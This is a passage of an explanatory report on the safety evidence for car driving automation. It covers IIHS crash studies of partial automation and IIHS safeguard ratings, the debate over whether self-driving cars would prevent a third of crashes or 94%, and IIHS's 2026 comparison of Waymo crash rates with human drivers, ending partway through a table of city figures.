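Cicchino looked for any benefit that was not visible in the claims data. From police reports on the same Nissan and BMW models, she selected the types of crash that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes caused by the study car and lane-departure crashes, meaning single-car crashes and sideswipes between cars going the same way. She excluded lane-departure crashes in which a driver was changing lanes, merging or turning, because the driver had probably left the lane deliberately. For the BMWs, she studied only lane-departure crashes, because the difference in brakes would have made any comparison of rear-end crashes unreliable.

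She then limited the analysis to interstates, freeways and expressways, which have no intersections and are where drivers mostly use these systems. Her statistical method was negative binomial regression, which estimates a crash rate from counts of crashes. In simplified form, the model is:

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + a + b × (1 if the car has the system, 0 if not) + adjustments for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex

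The regression finds the value of *b* that best fits the data, and e^*b* is the rate ratio. If *b* is −0.30, for instance, the ratio is 0.74, or 26% fewer crashes per mile. Crash counts usually vary more from group to group than chance alone would explain. Negative binomial regression allows for this extra variation. The simpler Poisson model does not, so its confidence intervals can be too narrow.

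The study's most useful check used roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Below 37 mph, the Rogue's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use partial automation on such roads. If ProPILOT Assist prevented crashes, Rogues that had it should crash less often than other Rogues on freeways but about as often on these slower roads.

| Cars with partial automation compared with cars with crash avoidance alone | Freeways and similar roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
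|---|---|---|
| Rogue, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Rogue, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On freeways, the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about a quarter fewer crashes of both kinds, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The difference was even larger on the slow roads used as a check, so something about these cars or their owners other than the system must explain at least part of the freeway result.

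Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues of those years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and Cicchino found from Nissan's marketing material that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The gap in lane departures on freeways was also largest in the dark, with a ratio of 0.57 (0.35–0.94). But according to IIHS, acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with poor ones. Better headlights are also unlikely to explain the gap in rear-end crashes, since the vehicle in front has taillights. Owners who paid for the option may have driven more carefully.

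The check could also be misleading because Cicchino knew how far the cars had traveled but not on which roads. Suppose that owners with ProPILOT Assist did 50% of their driving on freeways and other owners 40%. The first group would have more freeway crashes and fewer crashes elsewhere, even if both groups drove equally well. Correcting for this would lower the rear-end ratio on freeways from 0.74 to 0.59 and raise the one on slow roads from 0.57 to 0.68. The system would then look more effective, but a large unexplained gap would remain on slow roads.

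Dividing the freeway ratio by the slow-road ratio can remove effects common to both kinds of road. For rear-end crashes, the result is 1.30, which suggests that ProPILOT Assist increased crashes, but the interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.0 is also consistent with a reduction. The Rogues with partial automation had only 73 rear-end crashes on freeways and 54 on slow roads, too few to show whether the system helped or did harm.

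The crash-avoidance features gave clearer results. Collision warning and AEB cut the Rogue's rear-end crashes on freeways by 49% (ratio 0.51, interval 0.36–0.71), close to the estimates for other makes, so the data were good enough to detect a large effect. Lane departure prevention had an effect of about 10% on both makes, which was not statistically significant.

### "A convenience feature"

When IIHS published the study in July 2024, its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". Cicchino wrote more cautiously that there was "no convincing evidence" that it prevented crashes and that people should treat it as a convenience feature until there was.

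Her version is better supported. The BMW result rests on 72 crashes among the cars with partial automation and is compatible with anything from 32% fewer lane departures to 17% more. The study therefore found no benefit but did not rule one out.

The results also depend on how often drivers turned the systems on, which Cicchino did not know. In a field test of Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, and individual drivers ranged from 0.2% to 65%. GM's records showed that drivers had never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. If a system halved the crash rate while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their freeway miles, the overall freeway crash rate would fall by 10%, giving a ratio of 0.90, almost exactly the BMW figure. A study that compares cars by whether they have the system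 therefore can't distinguish a very effective system that drivers rarely use from one that does nothing.

The cars in the study are also old. The newest were 2019 models, and both manufacturers have since replaced the systems. IIHS acknowledges that newer systems may work better, but argues that the many years of data make the findings more compelling. More years of data do make a chance result less likely, but data on a 2013 BMW do not show how a 2026 one performs.

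Harkey's comparison is also too kind to partial automation in one respect. Heated seats do not encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

### What carmakers claim

Not all carmakers claim that partial automation makes driving safer. GM told reporters that Super Cruise "is meant to serve as an enhancement to the driving experience" and not as a safety feature, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Tesla has presented Autopilot as making driving safer, and has published crash rates for its cars with Autopilot on and with only their active safety features working.

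Tesla's comparison does not account for the type of road. Cicchino's figures imply that in 2021 the crash rate per mile was about 68% lower on interstates than on other roads. A system with no effect would therefore appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes if people used it only on interstates and the company compared those miles with driving everywhere else. Cicchino notes that in 2024 a researcher, Goodall, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap between the crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported. Tesla's published gap therefore overstates Autopilot's benefit, though Autopilot may still have some.

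Tesla's data have one advantage over those of IIHS and HLDI, because the company knows when Autopilot was on. The best study would use this information to compare similar drivers on similar roads. Research on Super Cruise came closer to this. LeBlanc and colleagues followed Cadillac drivers and found that they braked hard more often when driving by hand or with ACC alone than with Super Cruise in similar conditions. But hard braking is only a rough guide to crash risk. Leslie and colleagues compared GM cars with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and reported no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end or lane-departure crashes.

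### Evidence from newer cars

The most relevant recent figures come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, the partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. The study covers model years 2015 to 2023 and includes lane centering, though not always as part of a Level 2 system. It compares cars with various lane features to cars with none, and counts crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. "Lane keeping" here means lane departure prevention.

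| Lane features | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) |

MITRE, which carried out the analysis, lists lane centering among the features that brought significant reductions in injury crashes. The whole bundle did bring a significant reduction compared with no lane features, but the bundle without lane centering achieved most of it. Adding lane centering changed the estimate by about one percentage point, downward for all crashes and upward for those with injuries, and the intervals overlap almost completely.

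Two results are more favorable to lane centering. For fatal and serious crashes, only the bundle with lane centering had a significant effect, a 12% reduction, though the confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 21.2%. When the researchers split the cars by age, the only significant reduction was in injury crashes among 2020–2023 models with lane centering. Both results may be early signs that newer systems help, but results like these also turn up by chance when researchers test many subgroups, and PARTS found no significant change in effectiveness over time. Like Cicchino, the partnership did not know whether the features were on.

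HLDI's 2026 study of Mazdas is not evidence for partial automation either. Cars with the bundle that included ACC and lane departure prevention had 39% fewer property damage claims, but Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) does not list lane centering as part of that bundle. The reduction is evidence for crash avoidance features, though ACC may also have contributed.

### Drivers who stop watching

A system that steers well may still be dangerous if the driver stops supervising it. In the studies that Cicchino cites, drivers did other things more often when using partial automation than when driving by hand, and they looked away from the road more often and for longer. One of those studies was a four-week IIHS field trial. Misuse was common in another study, of crashes, near-crashes and similar events that happened with automation on.

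Drivers report the same behavior. In an IIHS survey, regular users of Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than without it, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. Many drivers also overestimate what the systems can do.

None of this proves that partial automation causes crashes. Drivers choose when to turn it on, and they may do so on quiet stretches where they would have looked away more anyway. They also use it less on sharp curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road. Still, drivers looking away could explain why the crash studies found so little effect. ACC might prevent some crashes by keeping a longer gap while inattention causes others, leaving the total about the same. If so, partial automation with better supervision would reduce crashes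 overall.

### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS began publishing ratings of these safeguards in March 2024, about two years later than planned. The ratings cover how a system interacts with its driver. They leave out how well its cameras or radar detect obstacles, according to Automotive Fleet, so a system could earn a good rating and still drive badly.

In the tests set out in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a driver tries to fool the car. The driver covers the monitoring camera with black foil, or hides their face behind cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap. They look down, or hold a phone-sized foam block. If the car uses the steering wheel to check for hands, IIHS straps an ankle weight to the wheel. The driver repeats nearly every test three times, and IIHS counts the worst result.

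Each system starts at zero and receives demerits in seven categories. A system with 0 to 9 demerits is rated good, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor.

| Category | Needed for a good score | Reason | Demerits if poor | Good scores, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects where the eyes and head point and what the hands are doing | The car can't alert a driver unless it detects the inattention | 30 | 0 |
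| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds; a third, or slowing down, within 20 | A weak or late alert may not rouse a wandering mind | 30 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | Slows down within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out for the rest of the trip | A driver who ignores alerts for so long is ill or misusing the system | 30 | 1 |
| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | Keeps the driver involved in decisions | 5 | 12 |
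| Restarting after a stop | No automatic restart after two minutes, or if the driver is looking away | The driver may have stopped paying attention | 5 | 7 |
| Shared steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver steers within the lane | Switching off discourages drivers from steering | 10 | 11 |
| Safety features | Works only with the seat belt fastened and AEB and lane departure prevention on | These have proven benefits and automation does not | 50 | 3 |

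IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Teammate in the Lexus LS was the best. When the driver looked away and held the foam block in both hands, Teammate gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). Seven systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. Mercedes-Benz's system had no camera to watch the driver, and the two Genesis systems took no emergency action if the driver ignored every warning.

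The marginal systems were GM's Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise was the only system with a good score for emergency procedures, but it scored poorly for driver monitoring and switched off lane centering whenever the driver steered. Both Tesla systems scored poorly for monitoring, restarting after a stop, shared steering and safety features. IIHS tested them with software from before Tesla's December 2023 recall, so the ratings do not reflect any improvements from the recall.

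The overall ratings depend heavily on the demerits for safety features. A poor score for these features brings 50 demerits, which is enough to make the overall rating poor, and eight of the 11 systems rated poor had such a score. A poor rating therefore does not necessarily mean that a car fails to detect an inattentive driver. Ford's two systems had the best driver monitoring of the group and good attention reminders, and both would have been acceptable overall with a good score for safety features. Their main problem was that the automation could work without the other protections.

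IIHS has a reasonable case for being strict about this, because a driver who turns AEB off while using partial automation gives up a proven benefit for an unproven one. But the exact weights are a matter of judgment. Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 received 50 demerits and a poor rating, while Super Cruise received 46 and a marginal rating. Such a small difference is weak evidence of which system is safer.

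IIHS also lacks the most important evidence, on whether cars with better safeguards crash less. It has shown that its headlight ratings correlate with nighttime crash rates. To show the same for its safeguard ratings, it would need many more cars with good safeguards, as well as records of when drivers used the automation.

### Since 2024

IIHS expected carmakers to improve quickly, since each category had at least one system that did well and some fixes needed only a software update. Toyota, which owns Lexus, said it takes such tests into account, and Nissan said it was studying the results, Claims Journal reported.

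IIHS has been slow to test again, so it is hard to tell how much has changed. In January 2026 its ratings page still showed only the original 14 systems, on cars no newer than the 2024 model year. The page also listed a requirement, absent from the 2024 rules, that automation should not work above 80 mph.

The safeguard ratings also lack the incentive that has made other IIHS tests effective, because a carmaker can win an award despite a poor rating. IIHS (2025) named the Tesla Model 3 a Top Safety Pick in December 2025, although it had rated both systems it tested on the 2021–2023 model poor. The BMW X1, whose 2023–2024 system was also rated poor, won the higher award, Top Safety Pick+, in July 2026, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). Both companies may have improved their safeguards by then, but the awards did not require it.

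## The 2020 estimate that self-driving cars might prevent only a third of crashes

Partial automation still relies on a human driver, who can get distracted, while driverless cars (Level 4 and above) don't need one. In June 2020, IIHS published a study estimating that driverless cars would prevent about a third of crashes, on a condition that many headlines left out. Supporters of these cars often argue that they should prevent nearly all crashes, because human error causes 94% of them. Both numbers come from the same set of crashes, which federal researchers investigated between 2005 and 2007.

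### Where the 94% comes from

In 2005 Congress authorized NHTSA to study what happens just before a crash. Researchers around the country listened to police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone had cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 items of information. They included only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that had brought out emergency medical services and left a car or other light vehicle needing a tow. The estimates in NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) come from 5,471 crashes, which the agency weighted to represent about 2.2 million.

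For each crash, the researchers normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), they attributed this reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and could not attribute it in the rest. Of the drivers' errors, 41% were failures to notice something, 33% were bad decisions such as driving too fast, and 11% were mistakes in handling the car.

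NHTSA warned in the same memo that the critical reason is often only the last failure in a chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Two crashes in the survey show why. In one, a pickup with almost bald rear tires lost control in heavy rain while passing a minivan, and the researchers gave the driver's speed as the critical reason. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes the other, in which a Toyota with bald rear tires skidded on standing water and hit a utility pole. The researchers gave the tires as the critical reason and listed speed as an associated factor. Both crashes involved worn tires, rain and too much speed, but the pickup's crash counts toward the 94% and the Toyota's toward the 2%.

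Older studies had produced similar figures. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (Smith, 2013) lists a 1979 American study that found human error to be a definite or probable cause of 90% to 93% of crashes, and a 1980 British study that put the share at 95%. There is little doubt that somebody makes a mistake before most crashes, but officials went further. Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, cited the 94% on television in January 2018, according to Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020). NHTSA's website stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" in a section on the promise of automated vehicles.

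Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal crash investigator, called this use of the figure "dangerous" in January 2022. She argued that it held only drivers responsible and excused everyone else, including the Department of Transportation. Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that NHTSA said it would change the wording. The figure was also used in Maine, where a witness attached NHTSA's memo to testimony arguing that vehicle inspections do not make roads safer, although the memo states that the researchers never inspected the vehicles in detail.

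### Why automation would not simply prevent 94%

If a driver's error was the last in a series of causes, removing it might well have prevented the crash, even if bald tires or a badly designed junction also contributed. But a driverless car replaces the driver with a machine that can make the same error or a new one. As Smith puts it, automation "shifts some error from driver to designer".

The survey also contains only crashes, so it does not show how often people handle hazards safely. Suppose human drivers meet a million hazards and crash at 100 of them, 94 times through their own error. A machine might avoid all 94 but mishandle one in every 10,000 of the hazards that people handled safely. It would then have about 100 new crashes in addition to the six that were nobody's error, making it slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Any forecast based on the causes of human crashes has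 this weakness, because it can include the crashes a machine might prevent but not those it might add.

### How IIHS arrived at a third

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, re-examined the survey's case files. They sorted all the driver-related factors that contributed to each crash, not only the critical reason, into five classes.

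| Class of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving, with no other class of error | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal maneuvers, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Botched evasive maneuvers, overcorrecting | 23% |
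| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |

The percentages for planning, execution and predicting exclude crashes in the first two rows. They overlap because a driver can speed, misjudge a gap and swerve badly in the same crash.

Mueller and her colleagues then imagined that every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that the sensors would work perfectly, that the systems would never malfunction and that a computer cannot be drunk or asleep. Such cars would avoid the 33% of crashes that involved an incapacitated driver or resulted from sensing errors alone. The researchers assumed that the cars would otherwise drive as people do, choosing the same speeds and making the same misjudgments, so the other 67% of crashes could still happen. A chart in IIHS's *Human error and self-driving cars* (2020) divides these into 61% with other driver errors, 4% with unknown causes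 and 2% due to vehicle failure.

Many reports give the total as 34% because the first version of the paper did. That version's abstract, which appears in The Auto Channel's *IIHS Says Autonomous Vehicles Have Crashes Too* (2020), gives 24% for sensing errors and 39% for planning errors, but both figures changed in the journal version.

The estimate of a third is probably too low, even on the study's own assumptions. It counted a crash as preventable through better sensing only if the driver had made no other type of error. If someone looked down at a phone while speeding, the crash fell among the 67% not counted as preventable, though a machine watching the road at the same speed might have braked in time. NHTSA's researchers had named a failure to notice something as the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes, compared with the 23% that IIHS counted. The two classifications do not match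 exactly, but much of the gap probably consists of crashes like this one. The survey also left out the hours from midnight to 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is common, so the 10% for incapacitation is probably low too. On the other hand, the study assumed perfect sensors, which raises the estimate.

IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) uses the death of Elaine Herzberg to show that seeing a hazard is not enough to avoid a crash. An Uber test vehicle hit Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The system had trouble identifying her at first, and once it had, it failed to predict that she would cross its path and did not take the right evasive action. The crash shows that a machine can make errors of prediction and execution, but a single test vehicle can't show how common they would be. The example is also imperfect because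 the trouble began with perception.

The study's main conclusion was about design. Drivers mostly choose to speed or make illegal maneuvers, and a passenger in a hurry may want the car to do the same. Mueller said that designers would have to put safety ahead of riders' preferences if the cars were to be safer than people. She called obeying traffic laws "a starting point"; the cars would also have to drive defensively, for example by slowing down more than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

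### The reply from the self-driving industry

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, objected on the day the study came out. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) praised the analysis of human crashes but rejected the idea that automated cars would speed and break the law, since engineers can program them never to do either. Speeding contributed to 23% of crashes and illegal maneuvers to 15%, so PAVE added 38% to the original 34% and concluded that the study implied automated cars could prevent 72% of crashes.

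PAVE counted some crashes twice in its sum, because one crash can involve both speeding and an illegal maneuver, such as running a red light at 60 mph. With the journal's figures, the total would be 71% if the two never occurred together and 56% if every illegal maneuver also involved speeding. Also, keeping to the speed limit would not prevent all the speeding crashes, because IIHS's planning errors include driving too fast for the conditions. The Toyota that skidded into the pole, for example, had been traveling near the limit. PAVE also described the study as a forecast of road deaths, but the study covered crashes in which most people survived.

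PAVE's figure was conservative in other ways, because it excluded any benefit from automated cars making fewer errors of prediction or execution. Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* quotes a blog post in which the coalition claimed "a huge advantage" for the cars in execution. The coalition compared the IIHS conclusion to saying that "a marble won’t roll very far if it’s not round". It dismissed the Uber crash as an outlier and said that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

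Jessica Cicchino, one of the study's authors, did not dispute that better-designed cars would prevent more crashes. She told Reuters that the goal had been to show that, unless developers dealt with the other errors, "self-driving cars won’t deliver massive safety benefits" (Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020)). She also told the Associated Press that the cars would prevent more crashes if they obeyed all traffic laws, and fewer if they drove more like people. PAVE would hardly disagree with that. Both sides accepted the crash data and differed over what sort of car to assume, and the same crashes can support very different forecasts:

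| Assumption about the cars | Share of crashes prevented |
|---|---|
| They notice everything and are never impaired, but otherwise drive like people (IIHS) | 33% |
| They also never speed or make illegal maneuvers (PAVE) | 72% by PAVE's sum; 56% to 71% with the journal's figures |
| They make no driving errors of any kind | 94% |

The IIHS assumption was odd as a prediction of what companies would build, since developers have strong commercial and legal reasons not to copy human speeding. It made more sense as a warning to designers and regulators. PAVE offered only its members' word about their intentions. Its position is easier to accept for driverless taxis, where the operator sets the speed, than for cars that companies might one day sell to private buyers, who may want them to speed. Partial automation gives some reason for concern, because people who use it tend to drive faster, as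 IIHS president David Harkey told a briefing for legislators in March 2023 (IIHS (2023)).

Others disputed how capable the cars would be. In *IIHS is wrong*, Templeton argued that most developers would call prediction the hard problem, and planning and execution the easiest to get right, because a simulator can test the software in dangerous situations millions of times a day. Missy Cummings, then a robotics professor at Duke University, thought even a third was too optimistic. In *Study*, an Associated Press story in Transport Topics, she said that cars with cameras, radar and lasers could still miss obstacles, and that no company had reliably solved this.

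In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues at Berkeley also tried to forecast from human crashes. They thought widespread automation would probably eliminate the many crashes caused by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers. By including recklessness, they made much the same assumption as PAVE. They were unsure about the remaining crashes, for which no driver is directly responsible, and warned that deploying the cars without adequate safety checks might increase crashes.

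### How the press and campaigners used the number

The first paragraph of the IIHS press release says that automated vehicles might prevent only around a third of crashes "if automated systems drive too much like people". The Reuters headline dropped that condition, and the story attributed the remaining crashes to mistakes that the systems were "not equipped to handle any better than human drivers". The study assumed this rather than finding it. Reuters did report PAVE's objection and its figure of 72%. The Associated Press wrote that the cars "will only stop about one-third" of the crashes that humans cause. The headline of Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2020) also omitted the condition, though the line beneath it explained that designers could avoid the other two-thirds by putting safety first.

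Writers who already doubted the technology welcomed the result. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Denounces Concept of Total Safety From Autonomous Cars* (2020) said IIHS had called a crash-free future a fantasy. Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets, stressed that the cars would still crash even if nobody drove any more, and quoted Mueller on the need to put safety before riders' wishes. Axios' *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* was more skeptical of the study and asked whether developers weren't already trying to avoid exactly these errors.

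People often repeated both the one-third figure and the 94% figure without their qualifications. NHTSA had warned against treating the critical reason as the cause, and IIHS had made its estimate conditional. The 94% figure has lasted longer in the case for automation. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces*, a research review, notes that several papers have cited it to suggest that automation could reduce deaths. In his written testimony for *Looking Under the Hood* in June 2025, the head of the industry's trade association still argued that removing "opportunities for human error" would help to cut crashes and deaths significantly, though the summary of his case does not give a percentage (Farrah, 2025).

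IIHS sometimes went further than the study. At the 2023 briefing, Harkey told legislators that IIHS did not expect technology to take over from drivers entirely. The 2020 paper did not support that prediction, because it assumed that technology had replaced every driver and examined how those cars should behave.

### What later crash records can test

When the study appeared, no company was running a large driverless taxi service, so researchers had little choice but to work from human crashes. They can now count the crashes of driverless cars directly. In July 2026 IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, according to *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement by GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices.

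If that comparison is sound, it contradicts the headline version of the 2020 estimate, that self-driving cars can prevent only a third of crashes. It is consistent with the study itself, which allowed for a much larger reduction if the cars were designed to drive more safely than people. The result is close to PAVE's 72% but does not confirm it. PAVE's figure is a share of serious crashes nationwide with no human drivers left, whereas Waymo's cars operate in a few cities among human drivers who can run into them, and the 2026 count includes much milder crashes. Cicchino had expected automation to prevent fewer crashes in mixed traffic than in a fully automated fleet, which makes a reduction of this size more impressive.

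The result also applies only to Waymo. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* points out that Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the industry. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* still found no consensus on how to evaluate the safety benefits of automated vehicles.

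A total crash rate also can't show why the cars crash less. Waymo's advantage might come from noticing more, driving more slowly or predicting better, and the 2020 study was about the difference between these. To test the study's reasoning, researchers would have to sort driverless cars' crashes into the same five classes and compare each class, per mile, with human crashes on similar roads. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automation, which provides some of the necessary data. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, used these reports to compile descriptive statistics on crashes that happened with automation on or shortly after it had been on, but made no claims about safety.

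## Waymo's cars against human drivers: the 2017 and 2026 studies

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. IIHS researchers have compared its cars with human drivers twice, in 2017 and in July 2026, and both times found that the cars crashed about two-thirds less often per mile. The comparison is difficult because companies report nearly every minor crash their automated cars are in, while people report only some of their crashes, so the researchers first had to make the two sets of records comparable.

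### The federal crash reports

The 2026 study relies on reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO). NHTSA issued the order in 2021 to find safety defects, not to measure crash rates. The order lists the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators that must report. They must report a crash if the automation was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the maximum fine for not reporting as $27,874 a day for each violation.

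At first, companies had to report any physical contact involving a fully automated car. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. A human driver would not call the police about that. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), most states require a police report only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, typically $1,000, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing the raw SGO count with police records would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

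NHTSA narrowed the gap on June 16, 2025, when it stopped requiring companies to report some minor crashes. Companies must still report every crash in which someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They must report other crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something. For example, if a driver taps a stationary Waymo and does $400 of damage, Waymo no longer has to report the crash, but it would have to if its car had hit the other one. The number of reports could therefore fall after that date even if the number of crashes did not.

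The order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive or how many cars they run. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that a company with more crashes than another may simply have more vehicles and drive them much farther. A single crash can also produce several reports, and companies can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of their written descriptions as confidential.

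### The 2017 study of Google's cars

Teoh and Kidd (2017), in *Rage against the machine?*, worked out the basic method before the SGO existed. Since 2014, California had required companies testing automated cars to report every crash that caused any damage. The IIHS researchers read the descriptions of crashes involving Google's cars and judged which ones met the threshold for a police report. On that basis, Google's cars had a crash rate 64% lower than human drivers did.

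Google's cars normally carried test drivers who could take over, so the result applies to automated driving with a human backup. Teoh and Kidd also acknowledged that they compared all of Google's reportable crashes with only those human drivers' crashes that people had reported. This weakened the test because a crash can meet the legal threshold for reporting and still go unreported.

### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

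To deal with this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, asked a different question about each incident: "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police", if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side? This covers both the legal threshold and people's reluctance to report. The sensors matter because they are exposed, and a light knock to one can cost thousands of dollars or leave the car needing a tow.

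They began with every SGO report on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
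| Of these, crashes in driverless operation | 64 |

Many of the duplicates were there because two companies had to report the same crash. General Motors, for example, filed its own report on each incident involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The researchers then excluded incidents that happened in places such as parking garages and hotel driveways, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

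All three researchers took part in the coding. A decision stood if two agreed, and they settled the rest by discussion. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable, but generally did not count one where someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They classed 80 crashes as reportable and 79 as "maybe", and included both groups, which makes the comparison less favorable to the driverless cars.

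For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes from the urban areas of Arizona, California and Texas where Waymo operated, and mileage estimates from the Federal Highway Administration. They left out freeways because driverless Waymos did not yet use them.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas and had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

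Both rates count the vehicles involved in crashes, not the crashes themselves. National statistics usually give the number of crashes, which is lower because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to Waymo's safety website, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi company's rate with the lower figure would make the company look much worse than it is.

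### Which crashes Waymo avoids

In the table below, the third column shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage, calculated from the study's rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With nonfatal injuries | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
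| Being hit from behind (two vehicles) | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 39 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 27 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's biggest advantage is in crashes that depend mostly on the car's own driving, such as running into the vehicle in front. Its advantage is smaller when another driver runs into it, as one would expect for a car that drives carefully among ordinary drivers. The coders thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, and 28 of the Waymos were stationary beforehand.

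A car that stops abruptly or in odd places might cause others to hit it, as cars with automatic braking seem to do. Waymo's cars were hit from behind at an estimated rate 40% below that of human drivers, so there is no sign of a net increase, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

The study provides little evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. It included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than people at avoiding them. Teoh and colleagues mention a more recent crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating that crash.

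### Four cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.20 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
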